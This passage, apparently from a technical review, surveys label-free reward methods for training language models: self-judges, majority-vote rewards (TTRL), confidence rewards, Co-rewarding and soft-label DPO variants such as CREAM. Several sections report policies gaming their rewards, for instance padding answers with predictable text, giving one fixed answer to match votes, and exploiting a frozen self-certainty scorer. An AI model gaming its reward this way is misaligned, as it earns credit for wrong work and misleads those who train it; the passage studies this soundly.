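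Their remedy takes the chosen and rejected answers from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected one, and the current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces the chosen answer. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

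Two rounds of this procedure, which involve as many training runs as four ordinary rounds, raised the win rate to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. Corrected for length, the rates were 27.9% and 19.9%. Four rounds with old rejected answers but no future model reached 29.1%, so the old answers accounted for nearly all the gain. A 2026 conference version of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* also reports benefits for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

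Old answers restore a difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers, but they can't correct a judge that rates bad answers above good ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method stops working if ordinary self-rewarding brings no improvement. Their win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. Training against an old model's answers may also partly teach the policy to avoid that model's style.

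### Judges that held up

In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents on tasks that take many steps, including household chores in a text-based simulation and online shopping. The model writes a plan, carries it out, and then reviews its own record, marking steps that neither followed the plan nor helped to complete the task. Each marked step loses 0.1 points of reward. The main reward, worth up to 1 point, comes from the environment, which checks whether the task succeeded. Training never directly rewards the model for its judgements.

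In the first 50 training steps, the self-judge's agreement with the oracle, GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. The share of bad steps also changed, which can distort a rate of agreement, but the published precision and recall imply that J rose too, from about 0.44 to 0.80. The gain shows that the judge kept up with the policy, but it doesn't prove that the model became better at judging the same material, because the policy's later records may have been easier to judge.

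Whether self-judgement helped depended on the size of the penalty. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, success at shopping was 64.6% without self-judgement, 73.4% with a penalty of 0.1 and 61.8% with a penalty of 1. The judge's mistakes therefore outweighed the benefit of its correct judgements once a penalised step could cancel the reward for success.

*J-Zero* trains its judge directly, using pairs of responses with an assumed order rather than the judge's own verdicts. One model sets tasks, another answers them, and the judge, a reward model with separate weights, scores the answers. There are two kinds of training pair. In the first, the answering model's response ranks above one from the task-setting model, which has had no training in answering. In the second, a response that combines solutions to several subtasks ranks above one written in a single attempt.

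These assumptions were often wrong at first. *J-Zero* used Claude Opus 4.8 to check the pairs from each iteration. In the first iteration, the answering model's response was better in 87.9% of the first kind of pair, but the combined response was better in only 21.1% of the second kind. The judge trained on equal numbers of both, so only about 55% of its labels were right. From the fourth iteration, the combined response was better in more than half of the second kind of pair, and this share later reached 70–80%. The share of correct labels for the first kind fell to about 66%.

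Over ten iterations, the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was largest, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style. However, the judge started as an established reward model, and it took only eight small training steps per iteration. That may be why the poor early labels did no visible harm.

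### What separates the two groups

The self-judges in StraTA and in the Llama-3.2-3B experiment that collapsed initially agreed with their oracles at nearly the same rate, 72.6% and 71.8%. The tasks and oracles differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it makes initial agreement an unlikely explanation for the different outcomes. Most of the reward in StraTA came from an environment that the model's judgments could not change, whereas the self-judge in the Llama experiment supplied every label, so no other signal counteracted its errors.

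*J-Zero* had no outcome reward to correct its judge, but the labels used to train the judge did not depend on the judge's own scores. If the judge overrated a fluent but empty answer, that score could influence the policy, but it could not become a label that trained the judge to repeat the mistake. The judge and the policy also had separate weights, so updating the policy did not change the judge's weights.

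Such protection isn't always necessary. Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models improved at safe answering over three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, with no outside labels after their initial training. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to use software tools, with rewards based only on criteria that a judge wrote and checked. The average score on several tests rose from 41.2 to 55.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and to 52.1 with the policy model as its own judge. The latter was slightly above the 51.0 from a reward for actual success. The records of what each tool returned may have made these attempts easier to judge than an answer with no supporting evidence.

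A self-judge can therefore be safe to update if it starts out accurate enough on the policy's own answers, but a less accurate one seems to need labels it can't influence. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor contributes. A direct test would add a small outcome reward to Llama-3.2-3B's training, or use a judge with separate weights, and check whether the judge's fidelity still falls.

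## What happens when agreement or confidence is the reward?

Training software can score a model's answers without asking the model to grade them. It can count how many answers to the same question agree, or measure the probability the model assigned to its own words. Neither reward depends on a judgment that could be biased by a well-presented mistake. But the model can increase agreement by always giving the same answer, and confidence by writing predictable text, even when its answers are wrong.

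### Eight answers and a vote

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a test's questions without using the answer key. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each that matches the label and 0 for the rest. Each time a question comes up again, the current model writes a new set of answers, so the label can change.

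The table shows some possible groups of eight answers to 17 × 24, which equals 408. A reward counts as right if grading against an answer key would give the same reward.

| Answers in the group | Label | Right rewards | Advantage of 408 | Advantage of 398 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 three times, 398 twice, three other wrong answers | 408 | 8 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 398 twice, 408 once, five other wrong answers | 398 | 5 of 8 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
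| 398 five times, 408 twice, one other wrong answer | 398 | 1 of 8 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 398 eight times | 398 | 0 of 8 | none | 0 |

When 398 wins with only two votes, the label is wrong, but the five other wrong answers still correctly receive a reward of 0 because they don't match it. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Early in a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's answers were widely scattered, and the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total on average.

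The 92% makes the signal look better than it is. The model solved about 13% of these problems, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 87% of the time. Training raises the probability of the accepted answers, and when the label is wrong, every accepted answer is wrong. In the group with two votes for 398, Youden's J is 0 − 2/7, or −0.29. Scattered answers offer some protection, because an answer that wins narrowly may lose the next vote, and updates towards different wrong answers partly cancel.

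This protection disappears as the answers converge. Only one reward is right when five answers are 398, and none is right when all eight are. Every advantage is then zero, so training on that group can no longer correct the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which the share of right rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

More votes don't help if the model's favourite answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this error from bad luck in sampling. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the probability of the correct one and m an odd number of votes. The chance that the vote misses the model's favourite is then at most

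$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

If ρ is 0.6, increasing the number of votes from nine to 65 lowers the label's error rate from 27% to about 5%. If ρ is 0.4, the same increase raises the error rate from 73% to about 95%.

### Gains beyond the first vote

TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Training with the real answer key did only slightly better on MATH-500. TTRL also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

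Some of these gains may not reflect better mathematical ability. The Qwen2.5-Math models had probably already been trained on many MATH-500 problems. Their answers also became much shorter. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average answer fell from 2,339 to 624 tokens, so the model may partly have learned to finish within the 3,072-token limit. Its accuracy rose by 45 points on these problems but by only 17 points on the hardest.

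Training on votes with TTRL raised the accuracy of single answers above that of the original vote, which one might expect to be the limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vote among 1,024 answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of questions, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. The paper labels the test AIME 2024, although the trained model's score matches Zuo and colleagues' result for AMC.

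### Why the favourite takes over

He and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to rule out such gains. Let p_k be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer in round k. The reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, and a KL penalty of strength β keeps the new policy close to the current one. The ideal update multiplies the probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and rescales:

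$$p^*_{k+1} = \frac{p_k\, e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p^*_{k+1}}{1-p^*_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each ideal update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. Suppose 398 starts at 25% and 408 at 12.5%, as in the group where 398 has two votes. With β = 1, three updates raise the probability of 398 to 48%, then 71%, then 87%, while the probability of 408 falls to 2%.

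A real update covers only a fraction η_k of the distance to the ideal one. Once p_k is close to 1, the remaining probability shrinks by a nearly constant factor:

$$1 - p_{k+1} \approx (1 - p_k)\big(1 - \eta_k(1 - e^{-1/\beta})\big)$$

The policy converges on the answer that was most probable at the start, and the derivation holds whether or not that answer is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a common wrong answer earns rewards and receives a growing share of the votes.

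The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that η_k never falls below some positive minimum. It also measures the KL penalty from the current policy in each round. If the penalty were measured from a fixed reference model instead, the winning answer's odds would settle at e^(1/β) times their initial value. He and colleagues tested the first two assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 answers per vote. The winning answer never changed on any of the problems, and its share of the votes rose from 7–15% to about 99% after 50 steps.

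TTRL's results show that a model's most common answer to a question can change when it trains on many questions together. Accuracy rose above that of the first vote, which could not have happened if the most common answer to every question had stayed the same. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one question can change the most common answer to another.

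### Rise and fall

Shared weights can also make the outcome worse than the theorem predicts. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward. Early in training, the model matched or beat one trained with an answer key on three competition tests. Its accuracy then fell while agreement among its answers kept rising.

Converging on the most common initial answer to each question would not by itself cause such a fall. An example in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model can also learn to give the same answer to every question. That answer always matches the majority vote, whatever the model's initial answers were. In the example, a model trained on majority votes worked through a problem about fractions and correctly reached 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

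He and colleagues varied four training settings and found that nearly every choice only changed when the decline began:

- With 32 answers per vote, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Larger votes identify the favourite more reliably, which helps it take over.
- Splitting each batch of 64 problems into 64 separate updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because most updates then used rewards from an outdated policy.
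- Lower sampling temperatures made the answers converge too early. A higher one delayed the decline but reduced the best accuracy.
- A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that the reward and the penalty pull against each other. The penalty was also very weak, since even with a fixed reference model the formula lets the odds grow by a factor of e^200.

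With the most stable combination of settings, collapse still came after roughly 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

The time to collapse also depends on the model. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute way to choose a model for reinforcement learning. Measuring it requires an answer key, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are right, although they say the method needs none. Larger models did not last longer. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter relative of Llama collapsed before its 3-billion-parameter version.

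### Five rewards, three ways to fail

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with four confidence rewards. These were self-certainty, the average log-probability per token, the probability of the whole answer, and negative entropy. Entropy, H, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

$$r_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

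All five rewards first improved accuracy and later reduced it, but in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

The probability reward made answers ever shorter, since each added token lowers the probability of the whole answer. Entropy and average log-probability don't penalise length, but they led to repetition. Suppose a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9 per token, so its average log-probability is −0.105. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 400 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.029, so padding the answer with predictable text increases the reward.

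Experiments on single problems show the sharpening more directly. He et al. trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training raised the model's confidence without changing whether its most likely answer was right. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

A model rewarded for agreement or confidence can lose the ability to solve some problems without a drop in its average accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* cites an analysis of majority-vote training in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while their average accuracy held steady or rose.

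### Why small datasets are safer

Whether training collapses depends on the number of different problems as well as the number of steps. When He and colleagues trained with the majority-vote reward for 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more, up to the maximum tested of 16,384. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. Training never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

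They suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes to its weights, whereas a large set pushes it towards a general shift in behaviour. The KL divergence from the starting model supports this, since it reached only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This difference between small and large sets would also explain why TTRL works, because a competition test may have only 30 or 40 questions. A majority-vote run on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 did not collapse either.

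"Safe" here means the model doesn't get worse on other problems. He et al. also chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every label was wrong and the model was converging on those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on AIME and AMC rose. As with Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, training had probably reinforced useful habits. A rising score on new problems is therefore weak evidence that the votes were right.

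### Updating or freezing the confidence scorer

Confidence rewards normally come from the current policy, but a frozen copy of the starting model could supply them instead. Evidence conflicts on which is safer. *Checking the Checkers* cites a comparison in which the policy learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer near step 100, while training with a live scorer remained stable for all 150 steps. But in longer runs by other researchers, training with a live scorer also collapsed. The 150-step comparison is too short to settle the question, since some majority-vote runs failed only after about 1,000 steps.

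### Co-rewarding

Zhang and colleagues' method, Co-rewarding, still takes its labels from majority votes but no longer lets the same answers both vote and earn the reward. It has three versions:

- Version I uses two wordings of each question. The model answers both, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other.
- Version II takes the votes from a *teacher*, a slowly changing copy of the policy. The teacher writes its own eight answers to each question, and its majority answer becomes the label for the policy.
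- Version III combines the two, so the teacher's majority answer to one wording becomes the policy's label for the other.

After each step, the software moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{policy}}$$

The value of α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the contribution of the teacher's old weights halves in 69 steps. At 0.9999, halving takes about 6,900 steps, so the teacher barely changes near the end of training.

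The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 mathematics problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Self-certainty | 68.4% | 44.8% | 35.4% |
| Entropy | 76.6% | 82.8% | 43.4% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Co-rewarding I | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Co-rewarding II | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
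| Co-rewarding III | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
| Answer key | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

Versions II and III beat every other label-free reward here, though training with the answer key still worked clearly better on MATH-500 and AMC. The untrained model did far worse on GSM8K's school problems than on the harder MATH-500, so much of the gain on GSM8K probably came from learning how to present an answer. Versions I and III also relied on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite the questions.

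Version I was stable on the MATH training set of 7,500 problems but collapsed on the set of 14,000. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the MATH questions are easier to rephrase in varied ways. Version I also gives the full reward to a policy that answers 0 to everything, since that policy answers 0 to every rewording too. Version II stayed stable on both sets. It makes this failure harder because answering 0 earns nothing until the teacher does the same, and the teacher changes too slowly to follow a brief drift.

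Zhang and colleagues also tried a teacher that never changed. Its labels stayed about as accurate as at the start, while those from ordinary majority voting improved briefly and then became almost entirely wrong. Unlike a frozen self-certainty scorer, a frozen teacher labels each question independently of what the policy writes, so the policy can't find text that produces a falsely high score by changing the teacher's judgment. However, the policy improved more slowly. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 88.4% accuracy on GSM8K with the frozen teacher and 94.0% with the updated one.

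None of the versions can correct a mistake that all the votes share. Suppose the model usually answers 398 to "17 × 24" but 408 to a question about 24 boxes of 17 pens. Version I then rewards 408 for the first wording and 398 for the second, so the effects partly cancel and neither answer quickly becomes dominant. If the model instead usually answers 398 to both wordings, both labels are 398. The teacher starts as a copy of the same model, so its majority answer is also 398, and training the policy on that label does nothing to change the teacher's answer.

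Relying more on clear majorities doesn't solve this problem. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it has a strong consensus, and Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the vote is close. Both methods reduce errors from narrow votes, but a wrong answer with 90% of the votes looks as reliable as a correct one with 90%. If 398 were the right answer to the question and 408 the wrong one, every vote and every reward would be the same, so no rule that uses only the votes can distinguish the two cases.

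## Do soft and distributional labels reduce the harm?

Under majority voting, votes of five to three and eight to none produce the same label, although the first is much less certain. A soft label preserves this difference by recording a probability instead of a verdict. It reduces the harm from wrong labels if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. It does little about confident mistakes, which are common when a model grades its own answers.

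### The first soft labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's method for using a model's feedback to train a harmless assistant, used soft labels early on. The judge read a conversation, a written principle and two possible responses, A and B. The software then rescaled the judge's probabilities for the two letters to add up to one. If the judge gave "A" a probability of 0.42 and "B" 0.18, the label was 0.42/0.60, or 0.7 in favour of A.

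In a second version, the judge reasoned step by step before it chose. The reasoning usually stated which response was better, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Anthropic therefore limited them to between 40% and 60%, and found that this led to better and more robust behaviour. Since most of the probabilities were extreme, the limit must have turned most of the labels into either 40% or 60%. Such labels record which response won but almost nothing about the judge's confidence. Using them amounts to assuming that the judge has a 40% chance of being wrong on every pair.

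Reasoning has the same effect on newer judges. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two RewardBench answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its verdict averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one.

RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a 2023 method, averaged each comparison over both orders of the two responses, as SELF-JUDGE later did. Wang and colleagues note that RLAIF trained a student model on the judge's probabilities but did not compare this with training on the judge's written verdicts. RLAIF therefore did not measure how much the soft labels contributed.

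These systems used a judge other than the policy being trained. *Constitutional AI* used a pretrained model or, when the judge had to reason, a model already trained to be helpful. Soft labels are harder to trust when the policy judges its own outputs, because the same weights produce both its mistakes and the uncertainty in its labels.

### What a soft label changes

Let q be the judge's probability that the first answer beats the second, and let m be the margin by which the policy's implicit reward favours the first answer. Soft-label DPO gives the label "first beats second" a weight of q and the reverse label a weight of 1 − q:

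$$L_q(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{dL_q}{dm} = \sigma(m) - q$$

This is the average DPO loss under random flips, with q in place of the share of correct labels. Soft labels therefore give the same average update and the same best margin, log(q/(1 − q)), as hard labels drawn at random with probability q. However, individual updates vary more with hard labels. If q is 0.7 and m is 0, the soft label gives a slope of −0.2 every time, while the hard label gives −0.5 with probability 0.7 and +0.5 with probability 0.3. The hard label's average slope is also −0.2, but its standard deviation is 0.46, more than twice the size of the average.

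This variation matters most when a large model memorises a pair that appears only once in training. If that pair has a wrong hard label, the loss keeps pushing the margin in the wrong direction without limit. With a soft label of 0.7 for the wrong answer, the loss stops pushing at a margin of 0.85. Memorising the soft label can still do damage, because with β = 0.1 that margin multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by almost 5,000.

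The two losses match only if the software samples the hard labels from the judge's probabilities. Often it records the judge's more probable verdict instead, so a probability of 0.51 becomes a certain win. Compared with these labels, soft labels change where training ends, because they give the margin a finite target instead of pushing it up without limit.

### Conservative, robust and geometric DPO

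*Conservative DPO* is another name for the soft-label loss. In its simplest form, it assumes every label has the same error rate e, so q is always 1 − e.

*Robust DPO* also assumes a known rate of random flips, but it corrects for them:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(m) = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) + e\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over label flips, the robust DPO loss equals the loss from correct labels, so it is unbiased. Its slope is σ(m) minus (1 − e)/(1 − 2e), as if the label were above 1. This makes the gradient from every recorded label larger, including the wrong ones. At an error rate of 30%, the effective label is 1.75, and flips cause 2.5 times as much variation as in ordinary DPO. If a model memorises a pair, nothing stops the margin from growing. The correction also needs an accurate value of e, and a self-judge's error rate is rarely the same for every pair.

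*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) puts the soft label inside the DPO formula. It replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities, which multiplies the margin by 2q − 1:

$$L_{\text{geo}}(m) = -\log\sigma\big((2q-1)\,m\big)$$

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up when the label is 0.7. For robust DPO, a label of 0.7 means an assumed error rate of 30%.

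| Loss | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 2 | Margin at which it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, hard label | 0.50 | 0.12 | None |
| Conservative DPO | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Robust DPO | 1.25 | 0.87 | None |
| Geometric DPO | 0.20 | 0.12 | None |

Conservative and geometric DPO initially raise the margin between the two answers by the same amount. Conservative DPO then lowers the margin if it exceeds the value implied by the label, whereas geometric DPO keeps raising it slowly. For a label of 0.5, conservative DPO moves the margin towards zero, while under geometric DPO the pair has no effect on training.

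In a test of geometric DPO, PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, was trained to write plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. The larger PaLM 2-L supplied the soft labels, averaged over both orders of presentation. Some of the labels were then flipped at random. The table shows how often the trained model's plans beat plans written by PaLM 2-L. Before preference training, the small model won 47.7% of these comparisons.

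| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

Geometric DPO won most often at every error rate. But its lead over ordinary DPO was 2.3 points when no labels were flipped and 1.3 to 1.5 points when some were, so the results don't show that it is more robust to flipped labels. Conservative DPO did worse than training on hard labels throughout. Each setting had only one run, and PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the final comparisons.

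On average, conservative DPO predicted PaLM 2-L's preferences between new plans more accurately than the other two losses did, so its poor result did not come from a failure to learn the labels. Ordinary DPO predicted 94% of preferences correctly on pairs like those in training, but only 62% and 66% when the pairs included plans by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, respectively. The paper argues that matching preference probabilities is a different goal from writing the best answer. If the policy also judges by its implicit reward, better predictions might help in later rounds, but the experiment did not test this.

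### Labels from the policy's own probabilities

The policy's implicit reward gives a probability, σ(m), that one answer beats the other. If the software uses this probability as the soft label q, the slope of the soft-label loss, σ(m) − q, is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the label.

Geometric DPO still strengthens the policy's existing preference in this case. At a margin of 1, the label is 0.73 and the push is 0.18. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that geometric DPO beat ordinary DPO when the policy supplied its own preferences during training. Ordinary DPO treats every preference as certain, so it exaggerates weak preferences the most. Geometric DPO exaggerates them less, but it can't reverse a wrong preference.

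Wang and colleagues point out in the CREAM paper that if a model is trained only to copy rewards from an earlier version of itself, the loss is zero when the two versions are identical, so the training does not push the model to improve. CREAM therefore compares the rankings that two successive models produce.

### CREAM: agreement between successive models

Each round of CREAM has four steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt and ranks them by its implicit reward.
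2. The model from the previous round ranks the same five answers.
3. The software calculates how far the two rankings agree and averages this over all prompts to get a *consistency rate* C.
4. The best and worst answers in the current model's ranking form a DPO pair. The label "best beats worst" gets a weight of C, and the reverse label gets 1 − C.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between the two models. It is the number of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1)/2, which here is 0.8.

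CREAM's loss is therefore soft-label DPO with q = C. Wang and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a penalty for confidence. The penalty is smallest when the policy has no preference between the two answers:

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \lambda\big[-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

Collecting the terms gives a weight of 1 + λ for the original label and λ for the reverse. Dividing by their sum, which doesn't move the minimum, gives

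$$C = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

With no penalty, C is 1 and the label is hard. With λ = 1, C is 2/3, and as λ grows, C approaches 1/2.

This result covers only values of C from 1/2 to 1, but the measured consistency can range from 0 to 1. The paper gives the first-round value as 0.73 in one table and 0.39 in another. If 0.39 was the weight in training, the loss slightly favoured the answers the model had ranked last.

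Because CREAM averages C over all the prompts in a round, it also gives a near-tie the same label as a clear win. This removes much of the information that motivated the method. Wang and colleagues want the model to learn less from pairs of similar quality, on which successive rankings tend to disagree.

The table shows average accuracy on five tests of science, common sense and school mathematics. Some of the training prompts came from the same collections, without their answers.

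| | Llama-3, ordinary self-rewarding | Llama-3, CREAM | Llama-2, ordinary self-rewarding | Llama-2, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| Round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | – | – |
| Round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | – | – |
| Round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | – | – |

CREAM prevented the large declines in both models, but it raised Llama-2's accuracy by only about one point. Llama-2 reached 59.4% after two rounds when an external reward model and the tests' own labels replaced the self-judge. Softening the labels therefore achieved only a small part of the gain possible with better labels.

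Wang and colleagues tried several simpler alternatives to CREAM on Llama-3. After two rounds, reducing the weight of the DPO loss without adding the reverse label gave at most 81.3%, compared with 83.4% for CREAM. Reducing the weight acts much like lowering the learning rate, whereas adding the reverse label gives the margin a finite target. Averaging the rewards of three separately trained models also gave 81.3%, and penalizing changes in the answers' relative probabilities gave 81.8%.

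A constant weight, chosen by hand from values between 0.1 and 0.9, also gave 81.3%. The measured weight in the second round was 0.92, close to the largest constant tried. The advantage of measuring C may therefore come from the first round, or partly from chance.

The quality of the second ranking mattered more for Llama-2, the weaker model. Its accuracy after one round was 50.2% when an external reward model supplied that ranking, compared with 48.8% when the previous round's model did. Llama-3's accuracy was almost the same in both cases.

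Agreement between successive models doesn't show that either ranking is correct, since one model is a slightly retrained copy of the other. C reached 0.92 in the second round, while the models' ranking accuracy stayed at or below about 70%. Those figures come from different sets of pairs, but they suggest that the labels considerably understated the error rate. If both models prefer the same wrong answer, their agreement raises the weight on it. This may be why CREAM reduced but did not prevent the collapse in Zhu and colleagues' safety experiments.

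### Keeping the whole distribution of grades

Suppose a judge can give an answer 3, 4 or 5 points. If the same grade is most probable for two answers, the judge's probabilities for each grade can still supply a soft label for the pair.

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most probable grade | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
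| Second answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.7 |

If the software draws one grade for each answer independently, the first answer wins 56% of the time, the grades tie 33% of the time, and the second answer wins 11% of the time. Splitting the ties evenly gives a soft label of 0.56 + 0.33/2, or about 0.73, which soft-label DPO can use directly.

Wang and colleagues tested this way of comparing grades alongside several others, using judges that graded RewardBench answers from 1 to 9 without explanations. They measured accuracy and squared error, which is larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

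| Comparison by | GPT-4o, accuracy | GPT-4o, squared error | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable grade | 84.0% | 0.118 | 72.2% | 0.192 |
| Average grade | 88.0% | 0.102 | 79.3% | 0.155 |
| Chance of the higher grade | 87.8% | 0.096 | 78.9% | 0.161 |
| Average grade, minus a penalty for possible low grades | 88.4% | 0.100 | 79.9% | 0.152 |

All three methods that use the distribution did better than taking the most probable grade, and the differences among them are small. Keeping the probabilities seems to matter more than the choice of formula. The penalty in the last row lowers an answer's score if the judge assigns some probability to a much lower grade. This penalty helped slightly, perhaps because a small chance of a serious fault is informative.

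Reading the probabilities from one short reply gives the same average as asking for the grade many times with the same prompt. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.64 points for a single grade and 0.21 for the average of nine, while the probabilities give the average without sampling error. Repetition is still useful if the judge explains its reasoning first, because the probabilities then depend on one line of argument, and only new samples show whether another argument would lead to a different grade.

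### A distribution over a group of answers

A distributional label can also cover all the answers in a group. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, trained small models this way. A stronger teacher model writes one answer to each prompt, and the small model writes several. The small model then scores its own answers with the teacher's answer as a reference. If r_k is the score of answer k minus the score of the teacher's answer, its target share of the group is

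$$D_k = \frac{\sigma(\gamma r_k)\,e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j \sigma(\gamma r_j)\,e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here γ and τ control how strongly the target favours the best answers (τ is unrelated to Kendall's τ). Training moves the model's probabilities within the group towards these shares, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

If the four answers to 17 × 24 from the first example score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher's answer scores 1, the target shares with γ = 1 and τ = 0.5 are 52%, 31%, 11% and 6%. Training here stops once the model's probabilities match these shares, whereas GRPO would keep raising the probabilities of the above-average answers.

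If the self-judge wrongly gives 418 a score of 1.0, the shares become 32%, 19%, 7% and 42%. The two correct answers together keep just over half, but 418 gets the largest share. Kou and colleagues prove that the target always preserves the order of the scores. They present this as a guarantee that the labels don't distort the ranking, but it also means that the target preserves any errors in the ranking.

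For comparison, Kou and colleagues also trained models with ordinary GRPO on self-scores that used the same kind of reference answer. A large Qwen model judged the models' answers against GPT-4o's, and the models trained on distributions won more often than the GRPO models in all 12 combinations of model and task. On geometry problems, Llama-3-8B won 45.7% of comparisons before this stage, 45.2% after GRPO and 63.8% after training on distributions. Kou and colleagues attribute the gains to greater tolerance of noisy self-scores, but they did not vary the amount of noise, and the two methods also differ in their training objective.

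### Probabilities as rewards

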